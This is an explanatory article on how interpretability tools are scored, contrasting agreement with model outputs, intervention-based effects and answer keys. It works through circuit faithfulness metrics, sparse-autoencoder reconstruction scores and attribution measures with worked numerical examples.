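# Scoring interpretability tools against model outputs versus against the world

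## What does it mean to score an interpretability tool?

Interpretability is the study of what AI models learn and how they arrive at their outputs. Developers design the procedure by which a neural network learns, but not what it learns. The finished model is a very large set of numbers. Anyone with access can inspect them, but nobody can tell just by reading them why the model gave one answer rather than another. Researchers have built many tools to help explain this. One tool might pick out a few components as the ones that do a certain job. Another might mark the words in a question that mattered most to the answer. A third might indicate that the model holds some piece of information partway through its processing.

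Any of these reports can be wrong, and checking them is awkward because people want such a tool when they don't already know the answer. Researchers therefore score the tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the field and finds that different methods come with incompatible metrics, often without a comparison against simple baselines. Some scores measure how well a tool's account reproduces the model's outputs. Others measure what happens when somebody tampers with the supposed mechanism, or how many answers the tool gets right on a test with known answers. A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another.

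### What the tools describe

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a piece of text that may be a whole word or a fragment. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities over its vocabulary. To write a second token, it runs again with the first one added to the input.

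Each part of a layer adds its output to a running total. Researchers can therefore treat an activation as the sum of contributions from all earlier parts, and ask what would happen if one were missing.

A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out one task. In a well-studied case, a small model is given the sequence A B C A B and predicts C. The circuit uses two attention heads, which are units that work in parallel with others in a layer's attention part. The first head writes information about each token into the position after it. The second, in a later layer, uses that information to find the token that followed the earlier B, and makes the model more likely to predict that token.

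An *attribution* is a score for how much each input feature or internal component contributed to an output. For an image classifier, it might be a heat map over pixels.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as part of speech or sentiment, from a model's activations. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain enough information to work out the property, but the model may never use that information.

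A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that approximates an activation h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of coefficients, most of them zero. The standard training objective is the squared error between h and Dz plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one concept a person can name, which individual neurons often do not.

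An *edit* is a change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, meant to alter one thing, such as a fact the model outputs. Many editing methods start from a claim about where the model stores the fact.

### Ablation and activation patching

Many of the scores require interfering with the model while it runs. Ablation means replacing an activation with zeros, an average, or a value from another input, to remove the information it carries. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that an activation of zero has no special meaning in a model, and that using zeros tends to push the model further from its normal operation than using a value from a related prompt.

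Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Lincroft and colleagues, who made PatchLens, a browser tool for people without a research background, give a simple example. They ran a model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and saved the activation at the word "Tower" in layer 20. Then they ran the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it normally completes with "Rome", and replaced an activation in the same layer with the saved one. The model then predicted "Paris".

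Without changing anything, they had also converted the saved activation into vocabulary scores, as if layer 20 were the last layer. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. This shows that the activation contained information about Paris, but only the patch shows that the activation can change the model's output.

Patching also lets a researcher choose which information to change. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" reflect that the sentence is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and replacing them with zeros may disturb all of this. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, copying activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the sentence changes the language.

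The direction of copying matters too. Copying an activation from a normal run into a run on an altered prompt tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying from the altered run into the normal one tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose component C fires only when A and B both work. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still broken, so restoring one component at a time misses both. Breaking either one stops C, which shows that both matter. If either A or B were enough to make C fire, restoring one at a time would find them both, but breaking one at a time would miss them.

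Real models contain backup components of this kind. When researchers knock out certain attention heads, backup heads make up for part of the lost effect, about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, so the original heads look less important than they were.

### Three things to compare a tool with

The most readily available comparison is with the model's own outputs. An *output-agreement score* measures how closely an explanation, or a model reduced to it, reproduces the original model's outputs. It is easiest to compute when the explanation can run by itself, as a decision tree can. The score is then the share of inputs on which the tree and the model give the same answer, which the literature calls fidelity. For explanations that cannot run, such as heat maps, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed one workaround in 2017, which is to show people the input and the explanation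 and ask them to guess the model's output.

A *causal-effect score* measures whether changing the supposed mechanism changes behaviour as the explanation predicts. If a tool locates the landmark in a certain activation, then swapping that activation should swap the city. If a tool gives every component an importance score, researchers can replace the components one by one and correlate the scores with the sizes of the resulting changes. These tests require a claim specific enough to be proven false. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes falsifiability a condition for using interpretability as evaluation, and endorses an earlier complaint that attention heat maps and similar pictures often help people's intuitions without providing a testable claim.

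A *ground-truth score* measures how often a tool is right according to an answer key that depends on neither the tool nor the model's outputs. The term can be confusing because it covers two different kinds of key. One kind describes the model's insides, either which components do the job or which information the model relies on. Normally nobody has this kind of key, so researchers build test models and plant a known mechanism in them. The other kind, such as an atlas that gives the city of each landmark, describes the world outside the model.

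Scoring a tool "against the world" could mean checking its output against what the model stores or against facts outside the model, and the two can give opposite scores. Suppose someone deliberately trains a model to place the Colosseum in Milan. A tool that reports "Milan" as the stored city is right about the model but wrong about where the Colosseum is. For a tool that reports "Rome", both scores are reversed.

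Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, similarly distinguish the features that determine the right label from the features that influence the model. They use the latter as ground truth, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. To find these features, they create artificial data with parts that can be cleanly removed, such as the wings in a drawing of a bird, and record how much the model's output changes when a part is removed. Because this ground truth consists of the model's own outputs before and after an intervention, a score against it is a causal-effect score.

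Scoring a tool against a fixed answer key has a known weakness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) mentions critics' objection that such a key stays the same whatever the model under study does. If the key marks one part of a signal as relevant but the model relied on another, a tool that correctly reports what the model used will score lower.

Circuit research has a score that falls between two of these categories. To test a circuit, researchers typically leave it intact, replace the activations everywhere else, and check whether the model still behaves as before. The formulas vary, but the score measures a form of output agreement that circuit papers usually call faithfulness. It is also the result of an intervention, since researchers disable most of the model to get it. A high score is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two intact systems would be that the circuit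 is sufficient for the behaviour, on those inputs and with those replacement values. It does not show that each part of the circuit does what its discoverers suppose.

### Faithful to what?

A good explanation should represent the model accurately, a property usually called faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a short opinion piece, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Both terms were already in use, but Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers kept confusing the two or never said which one they were evaluating.

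Plausibility alone is easy to achieve. A system that learns from human-written explanations will produce text that resembles them, but that text may have nothing to do with how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about cases like a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the reasons for it.

They also argued that a tool's usefulness does not show that it is faithful. In their made-up example, a tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve. Yet the highlights would reveal nothing about which words the model relied on, because they are chosen at random.

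From this, Jacovi and Goldberg drew rules for testing faithfulness, two of which bear on the scores above. Evaluators should not ask people to judge the quality of an explanation, and they should not use human-provided correct answers, because a tool ought to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. By the second rule, a high mark against an atlas is not evidence of faithfulness, because it measures agreement with what the model should have said. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that nobody could obtain correct answers about a model's reasoning, since a person able to write them would not need the tool. Planted mechanisms are an attempt to get round this difficulty, though only for models that researchers have built or altered for the purpose.

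Jacovi and Goldberg found that using output agreement to test faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They stated this assumption without defending it. The same process on the same input will give the same output, so if an explanation's outputs differ from the model's, the explanation is wrong about something. But it is doubtful that matching outputs imply the same process, since, as Lee and colleagues point out, two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts. Output agreement is therefore better at refuting an explanation than at confirming one. Even refutation needs some tolerance for mismatches, since every explanation simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves wanted degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes or no.

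Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave the two halves separate names. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the model, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its step-by-step account matches the model's internal steps. Formally, an explanation E of a model M is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs D to the extent that the intermediate values sᵢ it gives for each layer i closely match the activations xᵢ that M computes there.

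This is a much stronger requirement than matching outputs, but someone must still choose a measure of distance and decide how close is close enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and argue that the right precision depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation can also match the values without matching the computation that produced them. Barez and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders may reconstruct an activation very well by a different algorithm from the one the model uses. Elsewhere in their paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the explanation's causal structure to match the model's at each stage. Activation values alone cannot establish that, and interventions are the natural way to test it.

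The meaning of "faithfulness" remains unsettled. Jacovi and Goldberg later called the requirement "vague and incomplete". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, agree that it leaves important choices open, and show that established measures of the faithfulness of input attributions can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. When a paper reports that its explanations are "faithful", readers still have to find out which comparison the claim is based on.

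### An example with numbers

An example shows how far apart two of these scores can be. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with one right answer, and gets 800 right. Tool A reads the model's activations and gives its own answer to each question. Its answers match the model's on 970 questions.

A tool that agrees with this model 97% of the time, as tool A does, must be right between 77% and 83% of the time. On the 970 questions where A and the model agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so their correctness can differ only on the other 30. If A is right and the model wrong on all 30, A gets 830 questions right. If the reverse is true, A gets 770. In general, a tool's accuracy can differ from the model's by at most the rate at which they disagree.

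Tool B is right on 950 questions, 150 more than the model, so it must disagree with the model on at least 150 questions. Its output-agreement score therefore cannot be higher than 85%. No tool can score both 97% on agreement with this model and 95% on correctness, and a developer who raises one score far enough will have to lower the other.

Tool A's result is decent evidence that it tracks this particular model. The model gave 200 wrong answers, and A must have reproduced at least 170 of them. Someone could use A to predict the model's answers to similar questions, including its mistakes. But the 97% is no evidence about how the model gets its answers, because a second network trained only on the model's questions and answers, without any activations, might do just as well. A claim that the model looks up the city in layer 20 would need a separate test of that layer.

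Scoring the tools against known facts about the model's internal workings would give another result. Suppose the researchers had trained the model to copy any answer hinted at in the question, and asked each tool whether a given answer came from a hint. Tool A could get this right every time or never, and still have the same 97% agreement on the answers themselves.

Tool B predicts the model's answers poorly, since it is wrong about them at least 15% of the time. But it correctly answers at least 150 of the 200 questions that the model got wrong. Perhaps the activations contain those answers and the model fails to output them. That would be an important finding, and it is what people hope to show with probes that try to read truth from activations. Or perhaps B learned the answers from its own training data. B's 95% score is consistent with both explanations. Testing a version of B that receives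 the questions but not the activations would help distinguish them. If this version also scores 95%, the activations were not needed. If its score drops sharply, the activations probably do carry the information, and researchers would then have to intervene on them to find out whether the model uses it.

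## How is an explanation scored by whether it reproduces the model's outputs?

Comparing tool A with the model only required counting matching answers. A circuit gives answers only when researchers ablate the rest of the model, so its score also depends on what they replace the ablated parts with and how they measure the closeness of its output to the full model's.

### The test on one circuit

The best-studied circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the indirect object, here "Mary". Researchers call this the indirect-object task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposes a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. According to the paper, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs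 twice, and outputs the other. Heads at the second "John" detect the repetition. Other heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-copying heads away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" into the output. The circuit also includes heads that lower the score of the right name, and backup heads that take over the copying when the main ones are disabled.

The test had four steps.

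1. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, ran the intact model on the results, and subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. (A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.) The average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher on 99.3% of prompts.
2. They filled the same templates with three different names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy bought flowers for", and averaged each head's output at each position over these sentences.
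3. They ran the original prompts again, but replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. The 26 heads computed as usual at the positions where the circuit gives them a job.
4. They measured the logit difference again. It was off by 0.46, which left the circuit with 87% of the model's performance.

The three-name sentences have the same grammar as the originals but no repeated name, so they have no right answer. Averaging over them preserves what the sentences share, such as where a name belongs, and removes which name it was. Averaging over the original prompts would also have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the circuit is meant to detect itself.

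The multilayer perceptrons ran normally when the 87% was measured. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every multilayer perceptron after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% is therefore the score for the 26 heads working together with all of the model's multilayer perceptrons.

### Formulas for closeness

The score in this test is the *logit difference recovered*:

100 × [F(right) − F(wrong)] / [M(right) − M(wrong)]

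Here M(right) and M(wrong) are the intact model's logits for the two names, and F(right) and F(wrong) are the logits with everything outside the circuit ablated. A circuit scores 100% if it puts the right name's logit above the wrong one's by the same margin as the model does, and more than 100% if its margin is larger. A negative score means the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

This formula ignores every token except the two names. The *KL divergence* compares the full sets of probabilities. If the model gives token t the probability p(t) and the circuit gives it q(t), the divergence is

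D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) × ln[p(t)/q(t)]

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets are identical and has no upper limit.

The two measures can rank circuits in opposite orders. Suppose the vocabulary had only three entries:

| | "Mary" | "John" | Anything else | Logit difference recovered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | | |
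| Circuit X | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 100% | 0.33 |
| Circuit Y | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 72% | 0.02 |

The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities. The model makes "Mary" 12 times as likely as "John", so its logit difference is ln 12, or about 2.48. Circuit X has the same ratio and gets a perfect score, although it would usually output neither name. Circuit Y has a ratio of 6 and scores only 72% (ln 6 / ln 12), although its probabilities are close to the model's. The score therefore favors X, which better explains how the model chooses between the names, over Y, which better explains what the model outputs.

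Researchers also use these measures to find circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which starts from the whole model and works backwards from the output. It tests each connection in turn and removes it if doing so raises the KL divergence by less than a chosen threshold. On the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. People had already found all 68 by hand. When the same kind of score both selects and grades a circuit, a flaw in the score affects what researchers find as well as how much they trust it.

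Sparse autoencoders have their own version of the test. Researchers replace an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, let the model carry on, and measure its loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next in a text. If L is the intact model's loss, L₁ the loss with reconstructions and L₀ the loss with zeros in place of the activation, then

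loss recovered = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L)

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%. The formula compares two average losses, so the model could make different predictions with the reconstructions and still have the same average loss.

A bigger problem is the baseline, because zeros often damage a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with reconstructions and 12.0 with zeros. The score is 98%. If zeros had raised the loss only to 3.0, the same reconstructions would score 80%. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Karvonen,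 Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, call good reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient", because the designs that do best on it are often not the best on other tests.

### One circuit, many scores

The 87% may depend on how Wang and colleagues ran their test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that together define an ablation.

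| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, attention heads, neurons or autoencoder directions |
| What to replace | A unit's whole output, one connection between two units, or a whole path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zeros, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt |
| Token positions | Every position, or only those where the circuit gives the unit no job |
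| Direction | Destroy information in a normal run, or restore it in a run on an altered prompt |
| Target | The circuit itself, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

They then scored the indirect-object circuit again under other reasonable choices. Replacing single connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Taking replacement values from a single three-name prompt (*resampling*) gave lower scores than using averages, and ablating at every position also lowered the scores. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%. The combination that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, with connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. This means the circuit alone favours the right name more than the full model does,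 presumably because it leaves out something that normally weakens that preference.

Scores were also higher when the right name came second in the sentence, as "Mary" does in the example, than when it came first. They rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences in the averages.

Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the model's. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Taking the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

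The middle half of the scores for single prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues worried that a circuit could look faithful on average because very high and very low scores cancel out. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, think this spread is mostly harmless. They found that the worst scores tend to come from prompts on which the model's own preference is weak, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%. This explains the outliers, but it less obviously explains a 50-point spread among ordinary prompts.

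Wu and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each prompt in a grammar task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the two groups shared almost no connections. This is another reason for caution about averages, since a circuit chosen for its average score over many templates may not be the one the model uses for any of them.

Replacement values can add information as well as delete it. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With averages everywhere, the model was right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. With values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it was never right, because the replaced parts pushed it towards that sport. But resampling, which patches in values from other prompts, can also be the easier test. *Weight-sparse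 transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with resampling than with averages, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues argued that each ablation tests the circuit on a different task, not that the scores are meaningless. They showed this on models with planted mechanisms. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Because the program is available, nobody has to reverse-engineer the resulting model.

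One of these programs reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". In the compiled model, a connection runs from the input to an attention head, which uses it only to get the position of each letter. Whether that connection counts as part of the circuit depends on the ablation method. Resampling effectively leaves the connection intact because the positions are the same in every string, so a circuit without it still gets a perfect score. Replacing its value with zeros erases the positions, so the circuit fails unless it includes the connection.

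Conmy and colleagues tested algorithms that searched for circuits by resampling, but judged them against a circuit found by zero ablation, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues judged them against the resampling circuit instead and adapted them to ablate connections. All three algorithms then recovered the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

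On this view, the 87% measures how well the circuit picks the right name. The circuit doesn't have to work out that a name should come next, because the ablated heads still supply that information when their outputs are replaced with averages over three-name sentences. Someone who also wants to know how the model recognises that a name should come next can replace those outputs with zeros instead, and should expect a larger circuit.

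This is a good defence of some of the six choices, in particular the replacement value, but it doesn't cover everything that moved the score. Researchers who take percentages before averaging, or who average over a hundred sentences instead of a handful, don't have a different task in mind. Miller and colleagues themselves think some choices have a right answer. In their view, researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should test it by ablating connections. Wang and colleagues described their circuit that way but ablated whole heads.

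Compiled models are also a rather artificial test, because most of their weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a model trained on data. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. They decided in advance which component should do each step. During training, they swapped activations between inputs in both the program and the network, and penalised the network whenever the two gave different outputs. They also swapped the activations of components with no assigned step, and penalised any change in the output.

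The resulting network has a planted mechanism and weights that look much more like those of an ordinary model. Researchers can then score search algorithms against a known answer about the model's internals. However, a component outside the planted circuit can still add a constant amount to the output, because swapping activations between inputs doesn't reveal a contribution that never varies.

### What a high score establishes

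A high score shows that a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour under the test's prompts and replacement values. The 26 heads, counted only at the positions where they play a role, make up 1.1% of the head-position pairs in GPT-2 small, and a random selection of that size would be very unlikely to score as well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and all 75 ranked above their random sets.

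But more than one circuit can score well on this test. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's score. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. Someone using only this score would therefore leave out the extra heads.

The score misses the backup heads because they are redundant. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the main name-copying heads, performance dropped by only 5% because the backups took over. They therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The smaller circuit failed this test easily. The full circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one functional group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, they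 found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference of 3.56.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that the usual score measures how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it. The paper keeps that score, summarised across circuits of different sizes as in the MIB benchmark, but separately measures what happens when researchers remove the circuit.

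A high score is also a poor predictor of what will happen if somebody modifies the model. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes experiments that used circuits to decide which parts of a model to delete permanently. In one setting, circuits with higher scores preserved less of the model's performance, and the direction of the relationship varied by task.

### Matching the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on fewer than one in a hundred prompts, so these mistakes barely affect an explanation's average score. But reproducing them is the more informative test, as it was with tool A.

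In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored circuits separately on prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. They tested the original indirect-object circuit and three found by algorithms, using averages as replacement values. The circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The original circuit reproduced only 15% of the model's errors, although it recovered 96% of the logit difference under a version of the formula that subtracts an empty circuit's score. The gap between the two kinds of prompt remained when they selected circuits by KL divergence, which measures how closely a circuit matches the model whether or not the model is right.

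Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close to a tie, because errors might mostly be near-ties that any small disturbance would flip. The gap between errors and correct answers shrank in several tests on multiple-choice science questions but remained for every indirect-object circuit.

Adding 63 combinations of head and position to the original circuit raised the share of the model's errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. With only two names to choose from, a crude bias towards the repeated name would also have reproduced more errors, but the extended circuit did better than such a bias, and better than random additions. The original circuit had evidently left out computations that cause particular mistakes, and this didn't show in its average score.

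### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A flawed score could still help choose between circuits if it usually ranked the better one higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on pairs of equal-sized circuits, because a larger circuit might do better simply by keeping more of the model.

They gave each circuit two scores, F and Q, and tested F against Q. F is the negative of the average KL divergence from the intact model on 100 prompts, so higher is better. They computed it with resampling, with averages and with zeros. Q is the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit's top choice matches the model's, including the model's mistakes, and they always computed it with resampling. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of completions that are correct, meaning later than the starting year. A pair of circuits counts as misranked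 if F is higher for the circuit with the lower Q.

They began without a search algorithm. They took published circuits for four tasks and the planted circuits of ten InterpBench models, then made variants by swapping some of each circuit's components for ones outside it. With resampling, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of variants on the four published tasks. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros, which is no better than chance. The circuits that F wrongly ranked higher were on average about 25 points worse on Q. Zeros weren't always the worst option. In comparisons between the published indirect-object circuit and its variants, F misranked 33.9% of pairs with averages and 3.9% with zeros.

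Geng and colleagues then compared pairs of circuits found by four search algorithms, with both circuits in each pair coming from the same algorithm. On the four published tasks with resampling, F misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the algorithm (20.6% for ACDC). Replacing the KL divergence with a logit or probability difference gave similar rates overall.

Most of these errors were small. The wrongly preferred circuits were on average one or two points worse on Q. For a task with one answer per prompt, Q comes from 300 runs (100 prompts, each with three sets of replacement values), so one point is three answers, and some of the reversals may be noise. The large errors came mainly with zeros. Among the edited circuits for the published tasks, the wrongly preferred circuit was at least five points worse in about two thirds of the misrankings with zeros, compared with about one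 in nine with resampling.

Except on Greater-Than, Q is an output-agreement score, like F. When the two disagree, neither score measures the mechanism directly, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. With resampling, F and Q use the same kind of ablation and differ only in their prompts and in whether they compare all the probabilities or just the top answer. With zeros, Miller and colleagues would say that F and Q involve different tasks, so some conflict is to be expected.

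The InterpBench models come closer to a test of the mechanism because the right circuit is known. In one of them, Geng and colleagues made 30 altered circuits by exchanging three quarters of the planted circuit's connections. The altered circuits matched the model's answers only 11% of the time on average, compared with 99.9% for the planted one. F was never higher for an altered circuit than for the planted one with resampling, but it was higher for all 30 with zeros. This may be due to the loophole in the training, which let the other components add constants to the output. The planted circuit may need those constants to work properly, and zeros remove them. If so, zeros define a precise task, but one that the model never performs in normal use.

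Geng and colleagues have a similar explanation for misranking in general, which they call context distortion. The components in a circuit take inputs from components outside it, and when researchers replace those inputs, the circuit runs under conditions that never occur in the intact model. A circuit may then score well because it works well with the replacements.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the difference in Q was at least half a point and the wrong ranking also appeared on the second set of prompts. They put the intact model's signals back on some of the ablated connections, left the circuits unchanged, and computed F again. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of connections that, when restored, corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically a single group with 17 connections.

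This is good evidence that the replacement values can cause a wrong ranking even when they come from real prompts, since 49 of the 50 resampling cases were corrected. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the pairs were a selected group and the search made up to 50 attempts on each, looking only for changes in the right direction. Researchers also can't simply adopt restoration as a better score, because the restored signals may give the circuit information it couldn't compute itself. Geng and colleagues leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting the conditions in which it works.

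## How are claims about which inputs mattered scored, and do the scores agree?

A circuit's score depends on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. So does the score of a claim about the model's input, where researchers remove words or pixels instead of activations. These claims include attributions, which give features numbers, and rationales, which only pick out some features as important. People often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the k features with the highest numbers.

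Suppose a classifier reads the review "superb, witty and not boring" and gives a probability of 0.95 that it is positive. One tool's rationale is "superb" and another's is "not". Researchers compare the rationales by deleting words and running the classifier again.

### Three scores for the same explanation

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for rationales, along with a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives its predicted class on the full text x. Let r be the rationale on its own, and x∖r the text with the rationale deleted. Then

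sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

A good rationale should preserve the prediction on its own, so lower sufficiency scores are better. Deleting it should weaken the prediction, so higher comprehensiveness scores are better. With made-up probabilities, the two rationales might compare like this:

| Rationale | Probability from the rationale alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
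|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The word "superb" is nearly enough for the prediction by itself, so it does better on sufficiency, but deleting it changes little because "witty" is still there. The word "not" means little alone, but it does better on comprehensiveness because deleting it leaves "superb, witty and boring". The scores disagree without either being wrong, because sufficiency tests a word on its own and comprehensiveness tests the effect of deleting it.

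Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a score that also uses the sizes of the attributions. If φ is the list of attributions, f the model's output and I a change to the input, then

infidelity = E[(I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

where E means the average over a chosen set of changes. For deletions, I has a 1 for each deleted word and a 0 for the rest, so I·φ is the sum of the deleted words' attributions. The score compares this sum with the actual fall in the output and squares the error. Lower is better.

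In the example, suppose that deleting "superb", "witty", "not" or "boring" alone lowers the probability by 0.10, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.05. An attribution with these four scores has an infidelity of zero if the test deletes one word at a time. But its top word is "not", so sufficiency ranks it below an attribution that puts "superb" first. Its infidelity may also be worse when the test deletes pairs of words. For "superb" and "witty", its scores add up to a predicted fall of 0.15, but the real fall might be 0.30, since the only praise left would be "not boring".

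The attribution method that scores best can depend on how the test changes the input. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature, minimises infidelity when the test makes tiny changes to one feature at a time. If the test removes groups of features with a particular set of weights, infidelity is instead minimised by Shapley values, which average each feature's effect over different combinations of the others.

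### Why the scores disagree

Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these three scores can reverse each other's rankings, using a single example with four input features. The model outputs a score of 20 when all four are present, and removing one lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compared three attributions, using the two highest-rated features of each as its rationale.

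| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one score. The first attribution matches the effect of removing each feature individually, but features 1 and 2 alone produce a model output of only 1. Feature 1 has a large effect when the other features are present and very little without them. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its output. The proof shows that the ranking can reverse between scores for such a model, but not how often this happens in practice.

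Shanklin and colleagues then described eight measures in terms of three choices:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original;
- what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
- how to combine the results into one number.

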